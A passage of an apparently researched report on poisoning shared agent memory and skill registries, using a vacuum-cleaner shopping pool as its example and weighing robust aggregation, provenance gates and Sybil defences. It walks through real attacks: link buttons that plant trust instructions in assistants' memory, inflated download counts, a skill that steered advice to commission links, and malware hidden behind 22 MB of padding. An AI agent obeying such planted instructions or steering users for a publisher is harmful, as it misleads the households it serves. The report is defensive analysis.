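Most of the links sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive versions add a full paragraph of marketing copy to the assistant's memory. All the links came from real businesses rather than criminals, including one security vendor. A free software package provides the code for the buttons.

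Microsoft counted only attempts and does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether anyone bought something as a result. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in Copilot, its own assistant. But more companies were probably trying this than Microsoft found, because a search of email links would miss buttons that people saw only on websites.

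### If those memories fed a pool

Each planted instruction affects one person's assistant, but the damage could spread if agents pooled what they remember. Suppose 10,000 households share a pool, and 100 of them have real experience with vacuum cleaner B. The maker of B puts a button carrying such an instruction on a popular cleaning blog. If 2% of the households click it and half of their assistants store the instruction, another 100 agents will report that their users trust B. A check for Sybil identities would not flag these households because they are real.

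A pool could keep out "this user trusts B" by excluding preferences, as ShareMem does. Planted marketing copy would be harder to exclude because it looks like facts about the product. The pool would need a record of whether an agent learned each claim from using B or from a link.

MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, found that the AI agent OpenClaw stored web pages, users' commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. A pool built on such memories could not reliably separate a household's experience from an advertisement.

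### Fake downloads on ClawHub

Users of OpenClaw already share skills with strangers through ClawHub, a public registry. In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill on the registry, then named ClawdHub. The skill was called "What Would Elon Do?" and was advertised as a way to make decisions like Elon Musk.

In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, O'Reilly explained that he then ran a loop that repeatedly requested the skill's download address. The registry didn't limit requests or check for repeat downloads, so the count passed 4,000 and the skill topped the chart. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, people who used the skill saw a message telling them they had been harmlessly hacked.

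The skill reached far fewer people than its download count suggests. Paubox's *Malicious crypto skills compromise OpenClaw AI assistant users* reports that it reached 16 developers in seven countries within eight hours. MITRE's summary reports more than 4,000 downloads in an hour, but O'Reilly's own account makes clear that his loop produced that number.

It is also uncertain how many of the 16 came because of the count. Music Lab had an independent group for comparison, but O'Reilly had no second registry showing the true count. According to the skill's own text, reproduced in Open Skill Index's *What Would Elon Do?*, its catchy name was part of the reason they came.

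By March, ClawHub limited how often one user could request downloads and ignored repeat downloads within the same hour. *Hijacking trust* (2026), by the security company Silverfort, describes a second demonstration that bypassed these checks. ClawHub's developers had accidentally left a function open to the public that raised the download count directly. Silverfort used it to request more than 20,000 downloads for a skill that connected agents to Outlook email and calendars. Within minutes, the skill ranked first in its category.

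Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, and each time it sent Silverfort the user's name and network domain. That figure counts runs, so the number of users could be far lower. Still, the hidden code worked on real users' machines, including some at public companies.

Silverfort then asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for managing email and calendars. The agent picked the planted one, citing its high score, which ClawHub calculated partly from downloads. One trial can't show how often agents would make this mistake, but the result fits the herding that language models showed in the rerun of Music Lab. Here, though, the download count was false and the popular item was harmful.

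ClawHub's developers fixed the vulnerability within 24 hours of Silverfort's report. The fix protects the download counter from direct tampering, but an attacker with enough accounts and internet addresses could presumably still inflate the count by downloading its own skill many times.

### Criminal skills and the limits of screening

Criminals were using the registry at the same time. In early February 2026, the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to belong to a single campaign. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes skills that posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube summarizers and the like. Users who followed the skills' instructions first installed an extra program, which on Macs stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

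A single campaign was behind almost 12% of the skills on ClawHub. That share is far above the 0.1% of devices that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered a realistic limit for false data in federated learning, though publishing many files takes much less effort than reaching many phones.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a registry that had grown to more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share of the registry had fallen below 8%. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026) reports a lower rate of about 2%, with 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. Snyk's sample came from several marketplaces, which may explain part of the gap.

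It is harder to establish how many users malicious skills reached. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) reports that one skill had 7,743 downloads when Snyk's researchers found it. But O'Reilly had just shown that anyone could inflate a skill's download count, and a download led to theft only if the user or agent also followed the extra installation step. ClawHub removed the skill on 3 February, and Snyk found a renamed version later the same day.

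ClawHub responded to the February findings by scanning published skills automatically. Unit 42 (2026), the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One file contained 22 megabytes of padding, enough to exceed the size limits of many scanners. Security firms have a commercial interest in finding such gaps. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* advises scepticism about one firm's claim that its test skill reached 26,000 agents, because the firm was launching its own skill marketplace.

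Two of the five skills in Unit 42's report resemble the manipulation a shopping pool would face. The first, money-radar, claimed to compare foreign banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any question, and to always use the links on that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so inspecting the skill at installation would not reveal what it would recommend a month later.

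Unit 42 describes a deployed skill that steered consumer advice for profit across separate users' agents, using commission links. It does not report how many people followed the links or whether they ended up with worse products. A product recommended through a commission link can still be a good choice for the household.

The second skill, letssendit, had agents send cryptocurrency to its operator's wallet before a new token launched. The operator bought tokens at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. Once the token went on public sale, outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for ordinary demand. Unlike O'Reilly's download loop, this scheme could create this false signal through real agents spending real money. Unit 42 does not report how many agents were involved or how much buyers lost. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts involved.

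### A shared store for coding agents

ClawHub distributes finished skills, and its users' agents don't automatically add what they learn. The company Mozilla.ai has built something closer to a pool of experience, though for programming. Its *cq* (2026) describes a store that agents search before unfamiliar work and add to when they discover something new. One example lesson is that the payment service Stripe can return a success code for a request it has refused and put the error in the body of the reply. Other agents can confirm the lesson if it works or flag it if it is wrong or out of date.

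Mozilla.ai later launched a hosted version. According to *cq exchange*, users can store lessons in private spaces, and every agent can read a public commons. At launch, only Mozilla.ai could add lessons to that commons, and the company was still building a process for outside contributions. Its code repository also describes the commons as seeded by Mozilla.ai. Finding no poisoned lessons there would show little about how well the system resists poisoning, because outsiders have had no ordinary way to contribute.

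cq's design document, *Architecture*, describes the rules for a more open version. A new lesson starts with a confidence of 0.5, and confirmations raise it. A person must approve the lesson before it moves from an agent's local store to an organization's store, and human reviewers check it again before it enters the public commons. A contributor's good reputation doesn't reduce this scrutiny.

In an early version of the software, each confirmation added 0.1 to a lesson's score and each flag subtracted 0.15. If nothing checked that accounts were independent, one party with four accounts could have raised a false lesson from 0.5 to 0.9. Three honest flags would then have lowered it to 0.45. The design tries to prevent this manipulation by giving more weight to varied sources, so three agents from three organizations count for more than 800 agents from two. Each confirmation also includes the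 language model family behind it, so a reader can tell whether all the support comes from agents that may share the same blind spots.

These rules would be harder to apply to vacuum cleaners. Most households don't belong to an organization that can vouch for them, so a system would have to count accounts instead of independent organizations. A coding agent can also confirm the Stripe lesson as soon as its program runs, while a household may need months to find out whether B's motor lasts.

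*Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), the original proposal for cq, also considers requiring a deposit that contributors lose if their lessons prove false. Wilson warns that rich companies could "pay to pollute" by treating lost deposits as an advertising cost. He would give deposits less weight than independent confirmation and human review, make new claims more expensive than confirmations, and flag anyone who contributes an unusually large share of the lessons on one subject.

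Wilson also proposes that confidence in a lesson start to fall after 90 days without new confirmation. This would clear out old advice about software that has changed, but it could also weaken a true lesson about a vacuum cleaner that few people buy.

Early in the project, cq's local and private stores and its review queue worked, but the identity system and automatic filters were mostly plans. The proposal's example of a lesson confirmed by 847 agents in 312 organizations is hypothetical, since its first observation is dated January 2025, more than a year before Mozilla.ai started building cq.

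### No documented attack on a consumer pool

None of these cases shows a seller poisoning a pool that automatically combines experience from different consumers' agents. The published incidents run only to June 2026, and there may have been later or less publicized attacks.

The absence of reported attacks would be stronger evidence that attacks are rare if many such pools were operating. Suppose three had run for a year, each with a 60% chance of being attacked. The chance of hearing about no attacks would be 6% if every attack became public and 34% if only half did.

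Outsiders would also have trouble finding an attack. Microsoft could read the planted instructions because they were in links sent by email, and Unit 42 could inspect money-radar because ClawHub's files are public. In a private pool, only the operator could compare the contributions with what the agents recommended. A household that bought B because of a false lesson would see an ordinary recommendation and a completed order.

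## Robust averaging and its cost to minority preferences

An operator that can't tell which accounts are fake can still limit the harm they do by replacing the plain average with a robust aggregation rule, whose result shifts only slightly when a limited number of contributions are false. Most such rules reduce the influence of contributions that lie far from the rest, which on the vacuum-cleaner street are the ones from homes with pets.

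Suppose each household's agent sends the pool a score between −1 and +1, where a negative score favours A and a positive one favours B. The 80 homes without pets each send −0.5 and the 20 pet homes each send +0.9, so the mean is −0.22.

### Four robust rules

The median is the middle score in sorted order. For a model made of many numbers, the server takes the median of each number separately. The result stays within the range of the honest scores as long as fewer than half of all scores are false. On this street the median is −0.5, and the pet homes' scores don't affect it. It would still be −0.5 if every pet home raised its score to +1, or if there were 49 pet homes instead of 20. The mean, by contrast, would favour B once 36 of the 100 homes had pets, because pet owners feel more strongly.

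The trimmed mean drops the b lowest and b highest scores and averages the rest:

TM = (x₍b+1₎ + … + x₍n−b₎) / (n − 2b)

Here x₍₁₎ is the lowest of the n scores and x₍n₎ the highest. The rule tolerates up to b false scores. With b = 20, it drops the scores from all the pet homes and gives an average of −0.5. With b = 10, it keeps half of those scores and gives −0.325, but it tolerates only ten false scores.

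Norm clipping, the cap on update size, gives −0.30 if the cap is 0.5, because it cuts the pet homes' scores to +0.5. Centred clipping measures size from a running estimate v instead of from zero:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this version can tolerate any false share below one half if the operator sets the limit τ correctly. It also shows that when honest contributors differ, outliers pull the estimate off target even if it starts at the true average.

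Krum picks a single contribution and discards all the others. It gives each contribution a score based on its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of false contributors the operator expects:

score(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the nearest neighbours j

Krum selects the contribution with the lowest score. It requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of contributors and f is the number of false ones, so it can allow for up to 48 false contributors out of 100. The operator has to guess f, and a single contribution may represent a varied group badly. On this street, Krum always picks a home without a pet.

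The table shows each rule's result for the 100 honest scores, and how many fake accounts B's maker would have to add before the pooled result favoured B. The fake accounts send whichever score between −1 and +1 helps B most.

| Rule | Result without fakes | Fakes needed to favour B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.22 | 23 |
| Mean with a cap of 0.5 | −0.30 | 61 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% off each end | −0.50 | 36 |
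| Median | −0.50 | 61 |
| Krum, told the number of fakes | −0.50 | 61 |

All four rules make the attack harder, but they also reduce the pet homes' influence. The median's protection is also weaker than its tolerance of "just under half" suggests. The attacker needs only 61 fakes, or 38% of the enlarged pool, because the 20 pet homes are already on B's side.

### Why a minority can look like an attack

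Robust rules can do harm even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a model to read handwritten digits on data from 20 honest participants. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the participants held different ones. A plain average reached 98.8% accuracy, and centred clipping matched it. Krum reached only 89.9% and the median 80.4%, mostly because they failed to learn the rarer digits. When every participant had similar data, all the rules scored about 98% or more.

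They also designed an attack that exploits this weakness by having every attacker copy the updates of one honest participant, which gives that participant's data too much weight. No filter can catch the copies by their content, because each is identical to a genuine update. With five attackers among 25 participants, accuracy was 92.7% with a plain average, which has no defence, compared with 91.5% with centred clipping, 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum.

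No averaging rule can completely remove the conflict between resisting fake scores and representing minority preferences. Suppose the operator wants protection against 20 fakes among 100 contributors, and the pool receives 80 scores of −0.5 and 20 of +0.9. If the high scores are fake, the honest average is −0.5. If 20 of the low scores are fake, it is −0.15. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so its rule has to give the same answer. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is −0.325, which is off by 0.175 in either case.

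Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this. The remaining error is at least proportional to δζ², where δ is the share of false contributors and ζ² is the variance among honest ones, and further training doesn't reduce it. But they show that if a single model can suit every honest contributor, the error can shrink to zero, provided there are few enough false contributors. A model that takes pet ownership as an input might suit everyone, but a single score for B against A can't.

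Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, express a rule's quality as a number κ, the smallest for which this always holds:

(result − honest average)² ≤ κ · (variance of the honest contributions)

They prove that κ can't be lower than f / (n − 2f), which is 20/60, or one third, on this street. If the 80 low scores are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly −0.5. But if 20 of those 80 are fake, −0.5 is wrong by 0.35, and κ must be at least one third to allow for that error. So any rule with this guarantee against 20 fakes must ignore the 20 pet homes here. The fixed cap in the table gives them some influence only because it doesn't offer the guarantee. Real scores would vary within each group, so a rule could give a minority some weight, but resisting fakes would still conflict with counting the minority's preferences.

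Differences between honest contributors can also lower the number of attackers that any rule can withstand. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove that the limit is not one half but:

f / n < 1 / (2 + B²)

B measures how quickly honest updates diverge as the shared model moves away from its best setting. The limit is one half if B is 0, one third if B is 1, and one sixth if B is 2.

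Recent work has not eliminated the problem. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies auditors who jointly measure how fairly a system treats people, when some of the auditors lie. It reports that the median's error stayed below 0.03 when honest auditors asked nearly the same questions, but rose to as much as 0.25 when their questions differed. *ProDiGy* (2025) warns that severe differences between honest participants can resemble an attack. *LEAN* (2026), a method for training a shared model on varied data, assumes that everyone is honest to avoid the need to distinguish attackers from unusual users.

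### Mixing contributions first

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy called bucketing, which makes contributions more alike before a robust rule compares them. The server shuffles the contributions, divides them into small buckets of size s, averages each bucket, and applies the rule to the averages.

Dividing the street into buckets of five gives 20 buckets. A typical bucket contains four homes without pets and one with pets, so its average is −0.22. The median of the bucket averages is therefore usually −0.22, the same as the plain mean. Buckets of two are too small, because nearly two thirds of them contain no home with pets and the median remains −0.5.

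Bucketing weakens protection against fakes because one fake contaminates a whole bucket. Ten fakes among 100 contributors could contaminate half of the 20 buckets. Wang and colleagues point out that even buckets of two can cut the share of fakes the median can tolerate from one half to one quarter. In the digit test without attackers, buckets of two raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6%. Under the copying attack, they raised it from 64.3% to 78.6%, still well below the accuracy of the plain average.

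Allouah, Gupta and colleagues instead use nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each contribution with the average of the n − f contributions closest to it, including itself. This lowers κ to roughly the minimum any rule can reach. But if the operator allows for 20 fakes, the mixing also turns each pet home's +0.9 into −0.15 before the median is taken.

Neither remedy would get homes with pets the right machine. Bucketing restores their weight in the average, but the resulting average of −0.22 still makes A the recommendation for everyone.

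### Splitting the pool by taste

As with the star ratings, splitting the pool by pet ownership gets all 100 households the right machine, because the result is then +0.9 for pet homes and −0.5 for the others. If nobody has recorded pet ownership, the server can group similar contributions (clustering) and combine them within each group.

Smaller groups are easier to take over. Suppose A's maker creates 15 fake agents that pose as pet owners and praise A. The fakes make up 13% of the whole pool (15 of 115) but 43% of the pet group (15 of 35). With 21 fakes, they would be a majority of the group and could set its median to any value.

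However, splitting makes the larger group safer. B's maker needed 61 fakes to flip the median of the whole pool. If the 80 homes without pets had their own group, it would need 81 to outnumber them, because the pet homes would no longer be helping it.

For the pet homes, the split looks worthwhile if the only choice is between A and B. A successful attack would leave them with A, the same recommendation they would get from the undivided median. They could be worse off if the fakes promoted a third machine that was worse than both.

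Small groups can also fall below the minimum size a rule requires. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that a rule's tolerance applies to the participants in each round, not to everyone registered. If four pet homes and two fakes are online, Krum's condition becomes 6 > 6, which is false, so its guarantee no longer holds even though only a third of the participants are fake.

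### Personal models tied to a shared one

Instead of sorting households into groups, a system can give each one its own model and tie it loosely to a shared model. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, do this by having each device k choose the personal model vₖ that minimizes:

Fₖ(vₖ) + (λ/2) · ‖vₖ − w‖²

Fₖ measures how badly the model fits the device's own data. The second term penalizes the model's distance from the shared model, w. If λ is zero, the device learns only from its own data, and if λ is very large, it adopts the shared model.

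In the simplest case, where the device is estimating one number, the solution is a weighted average:

v = (own estimate + λ · w) / (1 + λ)

Suppose the shared result is the median, −0.5. A home with a pet whose own trial gives +0.9 ends up at +0.2 when λ is 1, and its agent correctly buys B. When λ is 2, the home ends up at −0.03 and its agent buys A. A smaller λ also limits the damage from poisoning. If fakes push the shared result to +0.9, the agent for a home without a pet wrongly buys B when λ is 1 but still buys A when λ is 0.5.

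Li and colleagues tested Ditto for accuracy, robustness and fairness. They measured fairness by how much accuracy varied between honest devices, with less variation being fairer. One of the methods they compared with Ditto was designed for fairness and gives extra weight to the devices that the shared model serves worst. The table shows average accuracy in a handwriting test, with the standard deviation between devices in brackets.

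| Condition | Shared model | Own data only | Fairness method | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.4% (11) | 62.8% (15) | 80.9% (11) | 83.4% (9) |
| Half the devices train on random labels | 72.7% (12) | 62.7% (14) | 56.2% (13) | 76.2% (11) |
| One in five sends enlarged false updates | 31.4% (13) | 62.0% (14) | 29.9% (11) | 61.3% (13) |

The fairness method did badly under attack because it gives extra weight to devices that the model serves poorly, and a device with false data looks like one of them. In these tests, robust rules either improved average accuracy but made it less even across devices, or failed to protect the model at all.

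Ditto did best in the first two conditions. Under the enlarged updates, it was about as accurate as ignoring the pool. Adding a cap on update size raised its accuracy to 67.2%. The cap alone gave 79.5% accuracy when 10% of devices were malicious, but only 6.1% when 20% were.

These results depend on each device choosing a good value of λ. Li and colleagues had each device test several values on data it had set aside, and assumed that each device could tell whether an attack was strong. A household that rarely buys vacuum cleaners has very little data for such a test, and its agent may not know that the pool is under attack.

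The right amount of reliance also differs between households. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, study agents that mix their own estimate with a robust pooled one. For a large pool, their formula for the best weight c on the pooled estimate is approximately:

c = s² / [(1 + κ) · s² + d² + κ · Δ²]

Here s² is the expected squared error of the household's own estimate, d is the distance between its true preference and the honest average, and Δ² is the variance of true preferences across the street. If s² is 0.25 and there are no attackers, a home without a pet should give the pool a weight of 76%, and a home with a pet should give it 17%. If 25 fakes join the 100 honest homes and the rule is as good as theory allows (κ = 1/3), the weights fall to 48% and 15%.

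Households with pets should rely mostly on their own evidence whether or not there is an attack. The threat of an attack matters more for other households. In a simulation with 150 attackers among 600 participants, choosing the best weight between one's own data and the pooled data halved the error compared with using only one's own data. To choose that weight, a real agent would first have to estimate how unusual its household is.

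*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design in which users share only part of the model. All users share the layers that turn raw data into useful features, and each user keeps a private final layer that turns those features into an answer. The server applies a robust rule only to the shared layers. For vacuum cleaners, households could share the layers that estimate noise and suction from product data, while each household's final layer weights the two according to its own preferences.

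Toso and colleagues prove that the error caused by differing users then disappears as data and training rounds increase. The proof assumes that users need the same features, that training starts near a good solution, and that there are few enough attackers. With 50 honest and five false participants, accuracy on one image task was about 46% with a single shared model and 88.5% with the new design. Much of that gain may come from personalization rather than resistance to attack, because each participant had images from only two of the ten categories and the private layer could specialize in those. The gain was smaller on predicting exam scores at different schools, where the new design cut the error by between 3.5% and 17.7%.

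### When agreement looks suspicious

The rules so far treat agreement as a sign of honesty, which helps an attacker with many identical accounts. FoolsGold, introduced by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, does the reverse. The server adds up each participant's past updates and compares the direction of every pair of totals using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two totals point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A participant's weight then depends on its closest match:

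weight = 1 − (highest similarity to any other participant)

Further steps rescale the weights, reduce the penalty for honest participants who happen to resemble a fake, and push the weights towards 0 or 1. The operator doesn't need to guess the number of fakes. In one test, the method withstood 990 fakes with only ten honest participants. It did worst against a single attacker, because a lone attacker has no accomplice to resemble.

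Honest agents can also agree with each other, and this method would then reduce their weight. Suppose each agent's total records what it has learned about noise and pet hair. Two homes send (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), which have a similarity of 0.99, so each starts with a weight of about 0.01. A third home that sends (−0.2, 0.9) keeps nearly full weight. The method favours a home with unusual preferences only if no other home shares them, so it can still work against minority groups. If twenty homes with pets all discovered the same problem with A's brush, their agents would look like a coordinated campaign.

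Fung and colleagues report one case in which FoolsGold penalized an honest participant for supposedly colluding with an attacker. However, FoolsGold kept the attack's success rate below 1% even when all honest participants trained on the same mix of images, because random differences in training kept their updates distinct. Updates from personal agents might vary less if many of the agents run on the same base model and read the same product page.

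Attackers can also vary their updates. If one fake adds random noise to its update and another subtracts the same noise, the two updates look different but their combined effect is unchanged. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested FoolsGold on a model that predicts deaths in hospital. FoolsGold stopped fake hospitals that sent similar updates but not those that varied them. The robust rules in the same study failed once half the participants were fakes trained on real records with reversed outcomes.

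### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy is a way to stop a result from revealing much about any one person, and it also restricts how much any one person can change the result. In the version that protects whole users, any two pools D and D′ that differ by one user must satisfy this for every set of possible results E:

P(result from D is in E) ≤ e^ε · P(result from D′ is in E) + δ

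A smaller ε means stricter privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. To provide this privacy in federated learning, the server caps the size of each update, sums the updates, and adds random noise to the total before averaging.

The differential privacy guarantee covers one user, and it weakens quickly for a group. For k users acting together, ε becomes kε. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is small enough to ignore, and the pool would otherwise have a 4% chance of recommending B. One fake account can raise that chance to at most 4.4%. Thirty fake accounts could multiply it by up to e³, or about 20, so the guarantee would allow a chance of about 80%, though the real effect could be much smaller.

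Robust averaging also can't distinguish true reports from false ones, so an honest household that discovers a dangerous battery fault is subject to the same limit as a fake account that invents one.

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculated how many malicious users a private model could provably withstand without changing its predictions. Moderately strict privacy increased that number, but very strict privacy could reduce it because the noise made the model less accurate. The number was also lower when users' data differed more.

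Noise distorts averages more when a pool is split by taste, because each group contains fewer homes. If the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each group's total, the average for 100 homes typically moves by about 0.1. The average for 20 homes with pets moves by about 0.5, enough to hide all but their strongest preferences.

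## Designs that control what is shared, by whom and when

Medians, trimming and clustering act on contributions already on the server. An operator can also act earlier, by limiting what leaves a household or by holding back a claim until enough separate households support it. Researchers have tried some of these designs on AI agents. Support for others comes from experiments with people or from argument alone.

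### Keeping preferences with the user

In September 2026, Hu and colleagues released ShareMem, which shares lessons about tasks but not users' preferences. After a session, a language model updates the user's own collection of lessons, with instructions to replace personal details with a reminder of what to look up. Only these changes go to a second model, which decides whether to update the shared collection too.

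The table shows the range of average scores across four language models, in points out of 100.

| Benchmark | ShareMem compared with the user's own memory alone | Effect of also sharing preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (using websites) | +2.4 to +4.1 | Not tested |
| VitaBench 2.0 (delivery, shops and travel) | +1.3 to +2.5 | −0.2 to −3.2 |
| MemoryCode (coding to a user's rules) | +0.2 to +2.9 | −1.3 to −7.6 |

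Letting agents see other users' preferences lowered the average score in all eight comparisons. Each borrowed preference was labeled with its owner, and agents were told not to let it override their own user's wishes. An audit by a language model confirmed that agents broke this instruction in about 3.4% of the failed tasks, and in 11% of one model's failed coding tasks. However, sharing everything did slightly better in three of the eight VitaBench comparisons that measured success over repeated attempts.

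ShareMem helped most when users had no relevant experience of their own. On Mind2Web, the gain was 4.1 points for users who had never used the website, and it disappeared when nearly all users had. A household that buys a vacuum cleaner once every ten years is much more like the users with no experience.

The design doesn't stop false facts, because a lesson that misstates A's battery life contains no preference to remove. ShareMem's lead over local memory fell from 4.7 points to 0.3 when Hu and colleagues built the lessons from agents' own attempts, including mistakes, instead of from correct demonstrations. Consolidation could also spread an error to more users. In one coding test, it left a single shared entry, compared with 82 when a model wrote to the pool directly. The smaller pool scored six points higher, but any mistake in that entry would have reached every user.

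An operator can also check a shared skill against users' own needs before publishing it. In *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026), each user's system scores a proposed skill on its own private tasks, and the server publishes the skill only if the combined score doesn't fall. In all nine comparisons, the resulting skills beat those that users developed alone, by 4.3 points on average. As with SkillClaw's nightly test, a gain for 80 homes can hide a loss for 20 in the combined score. But here the scores arrive separately, so the server could also reject any version that makes homes with pets worse off. Lan and colleagues didn't try this, and a fake household could still report false scores.

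### Requiring independent support

In the PoisonedEvolution experiments, three false records among 30 were enough to put a harmful step into a shared skill in all 25 trials. Chen and colleagues then added a provenance gate, which let a lesson into the skill only if its supporting records came from at least three users in three separate clusters (groups of records that appeared to share an origin). No single source could supply most of the support, and closely matching wording counted against a lesson. With the gate, the harmful step entered the skill in none of the 25 trials.

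This is weak evidence, because all the false records in each trial came from one cluster, and the gate by definition rejects records from a single cluster. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the system already knew which records belonged together. They checked only one honest lesson, which passed with support from five varied sessions. False records from three fake accounts with different histories and writing styles might also pass.

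The gate could also block honest lessons from unusual households. If one household in 30 can't bear a particular motor pitch, only about 8% of 30-record batches will contain at least three such households. The operator could accumulate support over several days, but that would also give an attacker more time.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) describes a pool that collects endorsements for each item. Before an agent acts on an item from an outside source, its user or a verifying model must confirm the item. Each confirmation counts as one endorsement, and each identity can endorse an item once. After enough endorsements, the item is promoted, and other agents can use it without checking it themselves. If somebody rejects it, promotion stops, and the next users who want the item decide as a panel what happens to it. This could suit minority needs. For example, the households that look up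 advice on pet hair would mostly have pets, so pet owners would make up most of the panel.

Communities of up to 90 agents used this system to build shared knowledge for customer-service tasks. None of the malicious instructions that researchers directly injected reached the trusted level, and new agents with access to the knowledge did significantly better on telecom tasks. But an endorsement shows only that someone approved the text, not that anyone measured A's battery. The mathematical guarantee for the pool also assumes a limit on how many identities an attacker can obtain.

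Without such a limit, checks based on agreement can help the attacker. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that floods an agent's memory with consistent false entries. A defence that looks for memories conflicting with the rest then fails, because the false entries are now the majority.

### Making identities costly

One person can easily create many agent accounts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. A rule of one endorsement per agent would do little there to stop one person from endorsing a product many times.

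A pool can tie each account to something that costs money or takes time to build up. Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes, requires a phone number from a trusted carrier. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at about $3 per account per month. Ten accounts can be enough to push a weak note over the publication threshold, so with the phone check alone, an attack can cost only about $30.

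Random invitations make an attack much more expensive still. X asks a random sample of contributors to rate a note, and blocks publication if their verdict is much less favourable than the overall score. Selvam and colleagues calculate that inviting 1% of users multiplies the cost of an attack by 100, because an attacker needs about 100 accounts for each one that is invited. In a pool of 10,000 households with 30 fake accounts, if 1% were invited to report on A, the chance of three or more fakes taking part would be only 0.3%. The drawback is that if 100 households own B, a 1% sample will include only about one of them.

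*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) proposes making an agent's reputation hard to fake. Two parties must each use their own cryptographic key to sign a record of their dealings. An agent faces a heavy penalty if its endorsements come from fewer than three fields of activity, and past violations still count against an operator who registers again under a new name. The proposal's thresholds have not been tested against a real attack. In a shopping pool, a shop's signature on a sale would be harder to fake than a second household's, although the maker of B could still get shop signatures by buying its own machines.

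### Requiring agreement across groups

An attacker with many accounts has a harder job if a claim needs support from people who usually disagree. Community Notes uses this approach, known as bridging. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n with the formula:

r̂(u, n) = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. μ is the overall average, and iᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The algorithm uses past ratings to give each rater and each note a position on a scale of viewpoints, fᵤ and fₙ. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness that viewpoint doesn't explain. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. A note can appear publicly only if iₙ reaches about 0.40.

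On the vacuum-cleaner street, suppose pet homes sit at +1 on the scale and the others at −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for everyone. All 80 homes without pets rate "A is the better machine" as helpful, and all 20 pet homes rate it as unhelpful. Ignoring the penalty, the values must satisfy two equations:

0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 1

0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 0

The solution is iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = −0.5, so the pool withholds the claim, although its average rating is 0.8. If every home finds "A's battery lasts 40 minutes" helpful, iₙ is 0.8 and the claim appears. Group size doesn't matter in this example, so if pet homes already support a claim, 30 fake accounts that rate like pet homes add nothing to iₙ.

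The same rule also hurts homes with pets when they need something the others don't. If they are the only ones that find "B picks up more pet hair" helpful, its score is also 0.3, and the pool withholds a true statement that would have led them to the right machine. Asking raters whether a claim is accurate, rather than helpful to them, might reduce this problem. But homes without pets have no evidence about pet hair, and letting the homes with pets decide alone would bring back the weakness of small groups.

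Community Notes has a long public record. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites studies in which published notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%, and one in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But only about 9% of notes appear publicly, on average 26 hours after the post, a delay that would matter less for information about a vacuum cleaner than for a correction to a viral rumour.

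A shortage of ratings could be a more serious problem for a shopping pool. The penalty on iₙ works like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note:

iₙ = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97)

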